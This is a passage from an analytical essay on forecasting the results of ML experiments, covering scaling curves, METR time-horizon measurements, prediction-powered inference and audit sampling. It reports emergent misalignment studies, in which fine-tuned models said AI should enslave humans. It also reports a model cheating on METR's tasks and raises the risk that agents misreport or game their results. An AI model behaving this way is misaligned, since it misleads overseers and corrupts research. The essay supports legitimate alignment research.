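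*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says a common way to forecast task scores assumes that the average loss contains all the information needed to predict every task, and that scores follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the loss falls. The first assumption can fail because two models with the same average loss may be good at different kinds of text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability, even across changes in model design, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. That evidence would not cover experiments that compare training data.

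### Three curves through the same points

Suppose the research group tests three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last. Each model answers 200 items drawn from a large pool, and they solve 2, 4 and 8. The group wants to know how a sixth model, with a thousand times the compute of the third, would do. At least three curves fit the results:

- **Steady growth.** The odds of solving an item double with each model, from 1:99 to about 1:49 and then 1:24. Three more doublings give 1:3, or 25%.
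- **A plateau.** Five percent of the items are easy, and the models will never solve the rest. The odds of solving an easy item quadruple with each model, from 1:4 to 1:1 and then 4:1.
- **A sudden rise.** The easy items behave in the same way, but the odds of solving a hard one multiply by 50 with each model and reach 1:1 at the fifth.

The table gives the expected number of solved items.

| Model | Compute | Steady growth | Plateau | Sudden rise |
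|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 29 | 10 | 105 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 50 | 10 | 196 |

Testing a fourth model would not show which curve is right. Chance alone moves its count by three or four items, so a result of 12 would be unsurprising under any of the curves. If the group considers the curves equally likely, the expected information gain from this test is about 0.3 bits. Testing the fifth model would provide more than 1.5 bits, nearly all the information needed to identify the right curve. It would also cost about 90 times as much as the first three models together, though only a tenth as much as the sixth.

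Testing the fourth model on 10,000 items would separate these particular curves with less compute, because the expected counts of solved items would be about 769, 471 and 657, and chance would move them by only 20 to 30. But if the rise came one model later, the fourth model would solve about 475 items, which is too close to the plateau's 471 to tell apart. If the rise came two models later, even the fifth model would look like the plateau on 200 items, and no run can rule out a rise that begins with a later model.

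METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar difficulty as the reason METR does not fit its measurements of AI progress with a curve that levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can give very different ceilings. In the research group's case, a predictor that considered only steady growth would give a narrow interval around 25% and have no reason to widen it, which is again the problem of misspecification.

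### Jumps that come from the metric

Many supposed jumps in capability may come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the answer counts only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of solving the task goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. Steady improvement at each step then looks like a sudden jump in the score. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about supposedly emergent abilities.

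The argument applies to the three curves. If the curve with the sudden rise is correct, the odds of solving a hard item grow from about one in six million to one in 2,500 over the first three models. A count of solved items would almost certainly miss this growth. But if the group recorded the probability that each model gives to the right answer, it could see the growth in its existing results and tell the rise from the plateau without training a fifth model.

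There is good evidence for using measures that change more gradually than accuracy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that measures based on the probability of the right text generally gave smoother trends than accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training to forecast accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. It compared forecasts from its own measure, designed separately for each task, with forecasts from loss and from compute. The table gives typical errors on four of the ten tasks, in percentage points.

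| Task | Task-specific measure | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |

On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, with an R² above 0.9, but two of them were off by about ten points when extrapolated. The task-specific measure's largest error in the table was under four points, though it was not the best everywhere. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in compute, provided that the researchers controlled the training conditions.

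A series of small runs can predict a large one well when the recipe stays the same and researchers choose a good measure. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that careful choice of metrics removes some but not all of the irregularity, and Lourie and colleagues cite tasks where breakthroughs remained whatever the metric. Researchers also have to know what to measure. They can record the probability of a right answer when a test has right answers, but they can't do this for a harmful behavior that nobody has thought to test for.

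### A surprise from fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment was such a behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. Turner and colleagues reported later that year that experts surveyed before the result was published had found it highly unexpected.

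A predictor trained on earlier experiment records would probably have missed it too. Researchers who fine-tuned models on code usually measured how well the models wrote code, so the records would have contained few answers to questions about power or human welfare. The model and the technique were ordinary, but the combination of a narrow flaw in the data with a broad set of questions afterwards was new.

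Researchers have since found the effect in many settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists fine-tuning on wrong advice, reinforcement learning, and even training on harmless or unrelated data. It also notes that the measured rate depends on the dataset, model and training setup, which may explain why later results conflict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found misalignment in all four of its models after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, including those whose pretraining had made them better behaved before fine-tuning.

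*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 with size) and that models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

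Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested predictability most directly, in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as flattery and deception. Forecasters had to give the probability that a particular dataset would meaningfully increase a particular misbehavior in a particular model, so the study measured calibration, unlike the machine-learning studies in the previous section. The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen.

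Seventeen leading language models, prompted directly, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65 at picking out the cases where misbehavior increased (random guessing scores 0.5). Chen and colleagues' system did better. It has a language model read the dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it encourages misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often that misbehavior emerged in earlier runs and how often the model being trained already showed it.

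The table compares several forecasters by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, and the last row is calculated from that share.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
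| Inkling, an open model, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| 22% for every case | 0.5 | 0.172 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the full system, but its probabilities were worse than predicting 22% for every case. The formula's probabilities were better because it had been fitted to real outcomes. Its calibration error was 0.05, compared with 0.11–0.12 for the prompted models.

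The system stayed well calibrated on more capable models and new data, which is evidence against the strongest reading of the argument's third step. But every run was supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and Chen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, pretraining or larger datasets. They also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behavior in open conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from real training data, the models often did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

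The forecasters also did not have to think of the question themselves. In 2024, few people would have thought to ask whether training a model on insecure code would lead it to express a desire to rule over humans. The effect became fairly predictable once researchers had seen it and run hundreds of similar experiments.

### Scarce and disputed measurements at the frontier

Records are scarcest for the newest and most capable models. METR measures AI progress by the *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. For each model, it fits the curve

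chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long a task takes a human expert, β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The fit needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. As models improve, the second group shrinks.

The version of the test suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The mix of tasks also affected the trend. When METR revised the suite, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

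Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, close to the upper limit of the task suite. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that excluding the few public tasks reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its performance, but the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without the failures on short tasks.

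With so little data, people can read the trend in opposite ways. A METR researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering in 2026 seemed much too conservative a month after she made them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what models can do on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November version of METR's suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update under a title that describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

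Longer tasks do not solve the problem of new behavior. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the earlier suite in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimated horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
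| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | more than 270 | not given |

Such a range makes it hard even to check a forecast. A forecast of 60 hours would have been five times too high, roughly right or more than four times too low, depending on the scoring rule. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible judgment about one model, but a result inferred from the trend can't also be evidence that the trend still holds.

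## How many real experiments are still needed

The last step of the argument is that predictions cannot replace the most instructive experiments, and that the number of real runs needed is not small. That number depends on what the research group wants to conclude. Four runs can settle some questions, while others take hundreds.

### Runs for an average, a rate and a choice of theory

An average is the simplest case. The group wants to know how much a new training method helps across the many settings where it might use it, so it draws n settings at random and tries the method once in each. If the gains vary between settings with a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so to get within 0.2σ of the true average the group needs

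n = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 runs

Getting within 0.1σ takes 384 runs, four times the 96 needed to get within 0.2σ. The number of possible settings hardly matters. With 2,000 settings, the 96 runs become 92. The same calculation applies to repeated runs of one noisy experiment, where σ is the spread between repetitions.

Rare errors take more runs to measure. Suppose the group wants to show that fewer than 1% of the predictor's confident forecasts are badly wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of finding no bad forecasts in a random sample of n runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops to 5% at 299 runs. About 300 runs without a bad forecast therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. If one bad forecast turns up, the requirement rises to 473 runs. To pass reliably, the predictor needs a true rate far below 1%. Even at 0.5%, a sample of 299 would contain at least one bad forecast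 78% of the time.

Choosing between theories can take very few experiments. A yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, and identifying one of K equally likely theories takes log2 K bits, so 1,000 theories require at least ten experiments. Reaching that minimum requires every experiment to split the remaining theories in half, whereas testing one theory at a time could take 999 experiments. Noise raises the minimum. If 10% of results are wrong, each experiment provides at most 0.53 bits, and if 30% are wrong, at most 0.12 bits.

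| What the group wants to establish (95% confidence for the first four rows) | Real runs |
|---|---|
| Average effect within 0.2σ | 96 |
| Average effect within 0.1σ | 384 |
| Rate of surprises below 5% | 59 with none |
| Rate of surprises below 1% | 299 with none |
| Which of 1,000 theories is right, no noise | at least 10 |
| The same, with 10% of results misleading | at least 19 |
| The same, with 30% of results misleading | at least 84 |
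| Which of two theories is right, to 99% confidence, with 10% of results misleading | about 4 on average |
| The same, with 30% of results misleading | about 15 on average |

Real experiments often teach less than these ideal ones. In Igoe and colleagues' biology tests, the best method's first experiment provided 0.155 bits on average, so settling a hypothesis that is equally likely to be true or false would take at least seven experiments that informative. Still, the fourth step of the argument fails when the question is which of a few known theories is right and their predictions clearly differ. The step is much stronger when the group wants assurance that a long list contains nothing unexpected.

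### One shared error or many separate ones

The number of runs also depends on how much the group can learn about the other experiments from one result. In the example of 200 experiments that use a new training method, we can treat each forecast's error as the sum of an offset that all 200 share and a deviation specific to that experiment. The table shows the typical error of the forecasts for experiments the group has not run, after it corrects them for the offset seen in its real runs. All figures are in points, and we assume the results have no noise.

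| Spread of the shared offset | Spread of the separate deviations | Error before any runs | After 4 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

In the upper row, four runs are nearly as useful as 100, while in the lower row the group learns almost nothing about the other 100 experiments even after 100 runs. The forecasts look equally bad in both cases before the first run, so the group can't tell which case it is in until it has some results and can check whether the errors are in the same direction.

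Both patterns are plausible in machine learning. Nanochat's standard recipe already contained Muon, which probably affected every Muon variant tried there, so one or two runs might have shown what to expect from the rest. But it didn't affect changes to the training data.

### How predictions reduce the count

Forecasts can stand in for some of the runs when the goal is an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few real results with many predictions and still get a valid interval, whatever model made the predictions. With 2,000 experiments and 100 runs, the method goes like this:

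1. Average the forecasts for the 1,900 experiments that the group has not run. Say they predict a gain of 1.6 points.
2. Compare forecasts and results for a random 100 that it has run. Say the forecasts were 0.5 points too high on average.
3. Subtract the average error. The estimate is a gain of 1.1 points.

The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 × √( var(errors)/n + var(forecasts)/N )

where n is the number of real runs and N the number of forecasts without runs. When N is large, the second term almost vanishes, and the width depends on how much the errors vary. Their average size doesn't matter, because step 3 removes it. A predictor that was always exactly 5 points too high would be as useful as a perfect one.

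Bad forecasts make matters worse, however. If they vary as much as the results but have nothing to do with them, the variance of the errors is twice that of the results, and the group needs 192 runs instead of 96. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the forecasts by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the forecasts. With very many forecasts, the variance of the estimate is

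[ var(results) − 2λ × cov + λ² × var(forecasts) ] / n

where cov is the covariance of forecasts and results. This is smallest when λ = cov / var(forecasts), which is the slope of outcomes on forecasts from the earlier discussion of shrinking (0.80 for Claude Opus 5.5). Putting that value into the formula leaves

variance = var(results) × (1 − R²) / n

so the runs needed shrink by the factor 1 − R². The next table applies this to the R² values that Bansal and colleagues measured.

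| Predictor | R² | Runs for an average within 0.2σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, classifying leaves | 0.02 | 94 |
| Kimi K3, all eight tasks | 0.13 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all eight tasks | 0.49 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, toxic comments | 0.94 | 6 |

The best predictor overall saves about half the runs, and a weak one saves almost nothing. To cut the number tenfold, a predictor would need an R² of 0.90, or a correlation of 0.95 between forecasts and results. (The figure of 6 is only indicative, since the formula for the interval is unreliable with so few runs.)

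These R² values come from public contests, and the group would need additional runs to measure R² again in any new regime. If 20 runs gave a correlation of 0.70, an R² of 0.49, the 95% interval for the true correlation would be 0.37 to 0.87. The group might then need between 23 and 83 runs for its average. The basic method also assumes that the experiments with results and those without come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of distribution shift, but the group can't use the average error on familiar experiments to estimate the offset of a new training method.

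The result is also only an average. At an R² of 0.49, a single experiment's outcome still varies around its corrected forecast with a standard deviation of 0.71σ, and doing more runs of other experiments does not reduce that spread. A group could therefore know precisely how much a method helps on average and still have little idea whether it helps in the one experiment they care about.

### When the runs are few and the forecasts weak

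*PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from real results alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this holds only as the number of real results becomes large, but people most want the method when they have few. They have to estimate the best weight for the predictions from those same few results, and errors in the weight add to the variance. For normally distributed data, the method beats a plain average of n results only if R² is above 1/(n − 2).

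Mani and colleagues found on real data that using the same runs to choose the weight and to estimate the average also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The usual fix is cross-fitting, which chooses the weight on one half of the runs, estimates the average on the other half, then swaps the halves and takes the mean of the two estimates. Because each weight is then chosen from half as many runs, the threshold rises to 1/(n/2 − 2).

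| Real runs | R² needed, same runs for both | R² needed, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.125 |
| 96 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Astra's leaf forecasts, with an R² of 0.02, would be borderline even with 96 runs. Kimi K3's, with an R² of 0.13, would barely pass with 20 runs and cross-fitting. A group entering a new regime with ten runs and a predictor of unknown quality might do better to ignore the forecasts, but ten results are too few to tell. Mani and colleagues conclude that users of the method implicitly assume their predictions are good enough.

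Alignment experiments also require scoring the model's behavior after training. A second language model can act as the judge, with people checking a sample of its verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

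The saving can be much smaller. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and a judge is right 85% of the time with independent errors, the judge's verdicts have a squared correlation of only 0.26 with the truth. Using the judge then reduces the number of human labels needed from 100 to 74. In their tests, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when the best models of the time judged substantially weaker ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparisons between models are especially fragile, because a correction that suits one model may not suit another.

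This limit applies to scoring answers, not to forecasting experiments, as Opus 5.5's R² of 0.94 on toxic comments shows. But alignment researchers most need to measure the behavior of the newest models, and a judge is least likely to be better than those models.

### Spending runs where the predictor is unsure

So far the group has chosen its runs at random. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each experiment its own probability π of a real run, which is higher where the predictor expects to be wrong:

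1. Estimate the size of each forecast's error, for example with a second model trained on past errors.
2. Make π proportional to that estimate, scaled so that the expected number of runs matches the budget.
3. Use these probabilities to draw the experiments to run.
4. For each experiment that ran, divide the forecast's error by π. Add up these corrections, divide by the length of the list, and add the result to the average forecast.

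Dividing by π makes up for the uneven sampling. An experiment that had a 5% chance of running counts for itself and 19 others like it. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictor is poor. What the predictor's quality affects is the variance, which for the average over a fixed list of N experiments is

variance = (1/N) × average of [ (result − forecast)² × (1/π − 1) ]

It is best to run real experiments where the prediction errors are large. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès saved, at best, more than 80% of the measurements that classical methods required.

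The saving depends on estimates of the predictor's errors, which the third step of the argument gives reason to doubt. Suppose the forecasts miss by 1 point on each of 1,800 familiar experiments and by 5 points on each of 200 unfamiliar ones, and the group can do at most 100 runs.

| How the group sets the chances | Familiar runs | Unfamiliar runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 90 | 10 | 0.18 |
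| By correct estimates of the errors | 64 | 36 | 0.13 |
| By estimates that put the unfamiliar errors at 0.2 points | 98 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Half the budget equally, half by correct estimates | 77 | 23 | 0.14 |
| Half the budget equally, half by the wrong estimates | 94 | 6 | 0.22 |

With correct estimates, 100 runs are as good as about 170 chosen at random, but with the wrong estimates they are only as good as 28. About one time in nine, the sample in the third row would include no unfamiliar experiments, and the interval computed from it would be misleadingly narrow. The harm comes from a predictor that is most confident where it is most wrong. A predictor that claims the same accuracy everywhere doesn't cause it, because equal estimates give every experiment the same chance of being chosen.

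Later work addresses this weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make active inference overly noisy, and develops sampling rules to guard against this. The last two rows of the table show a crude version of such protection, in which half the budget goes to randomly chosen experiments. This does little harm when the error estimates are right and prevents most of the harm when they are wrong. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the original framework brittle. Their method learns a smooth rule for turning uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities, choosing the one that gives the lowest variance. A rule learned from familiar experiments may not suit a new training method, so including some randomly chosen runs would still be a sensible precaution.

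### Random audits of skipped experiments

To learn how often its predictor undervalues experiments, a group can run a random sample of those it would otherwise skip.

Suppose a group uses the predictor to pick 2,000 experiments to skip, then runs 100 of them, drawn at random, as a check, and none of the results is surprising. If 58 of the 2,000 would have given surprising results, a random 100 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. The group can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the list, or some 60 experiments, would have been surprising, but it can't tell which ones. If three of the 100 results were surprising, the limit would rise to about 7.6%, or 150 experiments.

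Missing sixty surprises may be tolerable if each would have moved a score by a point, but not if one of them was a training change that makes a model deceptive. A count of missed surprises doesn't reflect how serious each one is, so a group might give experiments with serious possible consequences a higher chance of being in the audit and weight the results accordingly, as in active inference.

Some groups of experiments can also have a surprise rate above the overall limit. If 200 of the 2,000 experiments involve the new training method, a random 100 will include about ten of them. If none of those ten produces a surprise, the surprise rate among the 200 could still be as high as 26%, or about 50 experiments. Moving 40 runs from the familiar experiments to the unfamiliar ones would lower that limit to about 5%, but raise the limit for the familiar ones from 3.3% to about 6%. The research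 group has to decide in advance which rate it would rather know more precisely.

It also has to decide in advance what counts as a surprise. One result in ten should fall outside a good 90% interval, so a single miss means little. A more useful definition might be any result that would have changed a decision and differs from the prediction by more than noise can explain.

### Entering a new regime in stages

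An audit covers only the list from which the group drew it. When training methods or capabilities change, the checking has to start again, and a cautious group would move forward in steps small enough to check:

1. Fix the list of experiments for the next stage and record a forecast and an interval for each.
2. Run a random batch.
3. Measure R², coverage and the rate of surprises on that batch alone.
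4. Recalibrate, and skip only the kinds of experiment whose forecasts passed.
5. Add the results to the records and take the next step, say to a larger model, with strict rules for skipping until new results justify looser ones.

The system that Saeed and colleagues built for declining uncertain questions works similarly. It keeps a separate threshold for each known regime and answers a question only when the estimated risk is below that threshold. When a labeled batch from a new regime arrives, the system uses half of it to propose thresholds and the other half to test them, from the strictest to the most permissive. A threshold passes if the data show with 90% confidence that fewer than 10% of the answers it allows are wrong. If none passes, the system declines every question.

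A group using the same standard for skipping experiments would need at least 22 real results at each stage if none showed an error, or 38 if one did. Calibrated intervals also require real results. A conformal interval with 90% coverage needs at least nine results from the new regime to have a finite width. The chance that its true coverage is below 80% falls from 7% with 20 results to 0.2% with 100.

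In an early version, Saeed and colleagues treated distance from the familiar data as a sign that an answer was probably wrong. That was true for some shifts but not others. For example, one unfamiliar set of questions was easy, while the model got a familiar-looking set wrong with high confidence. The final version uses distance only to decide which threshold applies, with a conservative threshold for inputs that match no known regime.

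Recording forecasts before the run keeps people from changing them, or the definition of success, once they know the result. It also keeps failed runs in the count, which two of the studies of language models left out. Researchers should also record the number of runs. If they test for a difference ten times as results come in and stop at the first apparent one, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Some versions of the intervals in *Active Statistical Inference* remain valid however often researchers check them.

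Running the experiments in stages adds little computation. If each stage uses ten times as much computation as the one before, three stages of 22 runs use only 11% more than the last stage alone. But a sudden rise in capability may begin at the last stage, and it could not be predicted from the first two stages.

### What the runs cost

An experiment takes roughly 65 chip-hours, judging by the average across all of Wang and colleagues' records. Their reinforcement-learning experiments, which they ran on a model of 7 billion parameters, averaged 407 chip-hours. These made up 6% of the records and used 35% of the computation.

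| Goal | Runs | Chip-hours at 65 each | Chip-hours at 407 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide between two theories, 10% of results misleading | 4 | 260 | 1,600 |
| Average within 0.2σ, predictor with R² of 0.49 | 49 | 3,200 | 20,000 |
| Average within 0.2σ, no predictor | 96 | 6,200 | 39,000 |
| Rate of surprises below 1% | 299 | 19,400 | 122,000 |
| Every experiment on the list | 2,000 | 130,000 | 814,000 |

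At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, 299 reinforcement-learning runs would cost about 240,000 dollars, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a leading AI company. However, a model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. If each run took 100 times the computation, the same check would need 12 million chip-hours, and hardly anyone would do it.

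The goals rank differently by time than by money. A run of 407 chip-hours takes about two days on a machine with eight chips. The runs of a random audit don't depend on one another, so 100 such machines could finish 299 of them in about a week. Ten experiments that narrow down 1,000 theories must run one after another, because each depends on earlier results, so they take three weeks however many machines are available.

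### Does this defeat the plan?

One objection to relying on a predictor without goals is that it would be too slow. Its forecasts need the most checking in new regimes, where alignment research matters most, and a predictor that cannot act has to wait for someone else to check them, so laboratories whose AI systems explore freely would stay ahead. Another objection is that a system that only observes can't tell causes from correlations, as in the earlier case where the content and quantity of the training data always changed together.

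The complaint about causes is the weaker one. Experiment records describe deliberate changes and their effects, so training a predictor on them gives it causal evidence, but only about changes that someone has already tried.

One reply to the complaint about speed is that forecasts can help rank ideas even when they save few runs. Kimi K3's first choice has 36% of the best idea's advantage in Bansal and colleagues' simple model, while its forecasts save only 13% of the runs needed to estimate an average. Wang and colleagues saw large benefits in their most compute-intensive setting, reinforcement learning for code. Three experiments picked at random from 16 fell short of the best candidate's gain by 4.16 points on average. Claude Opus 5's picks fell short by 2.20 points without records and by 0.83 with 34 records. Running three experiments instead of 16 saves about 5,300 chip-hours each time.

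But ranking experiments by expected gain favors improvements, and alignment researchers are often looking for failures. Wang and colleagues leave open how to balance immediate improvement against knowledge that would help later decisions. A group that always ran the three most promising candidates could go years without running a control experiment that would overturn its favorite theory.

Routine experiments offer a more dependable saving. If the 1,800 familiar experiments on the list pass a check of 299 runs, the group can skip the other 1,501. At the average compute per experiment, that saves about 97,000 chip-hours, roughly five times what the check uses. The check also remains valid for further experiments of the same kind.

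Experimental results can also be reused. With no records, Opus 5's forecasts for reinforcement learning were off by 5.98 points on average, and with 34 records they were off by 4.17. Those records took about 14,000 chip-hours to produce, and they improve every later forecast in that setting as well as answering the original questions. A group can also use a single random batch to measure R², calibrate the intervals and estimate an average, so it needs fewer experiments than the sum of the table's rows. It is less certain how much records help in a different regime, because Wang and colleagues tested transfer only among small pretraining setups.

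These replies justify using forecasts to choose experiments and run fewer routine ones, but not to replace results about a new training method. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith expects empirical research to be easier to automate safely than conceptual research, because experiments give feedback that people can use to evaluate the work. Replacing the experiments with forecasts would remove that feedback. Some projects have already moved in this direction for training purposes. Bansal and colleagues cite two systems, DSWorld and WMRL, that use predicted scores in place of real runs, and WMRL uses them as rewards for training research agents.

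The main alternative is an agent that runs its own experiments, such as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers of August 2026. An agent removes the wait for a person to write the code and start the run, but estimating an average to within 0.2σ still takes 96 runs. Wang and colleagues observe that research agents already propose experiments faster than they can run them. According to Bansal and colleagues, most agents run every candidate to decide which ideas to keep. Some use a language model to judge which candidates to run in full, and others avoid this because such judgments are often unreliable. Agents therefore need good forecasts as much as human researchers do.

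Agents' results also need independent checks, because an agent that chooses the experiments, runs them and reports the results could leave out unwelcome results or, like GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests, exploit the scoring. To show that fewer than 1% of an agent's reported results were false, a group would have to independently repeat about 300 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong.
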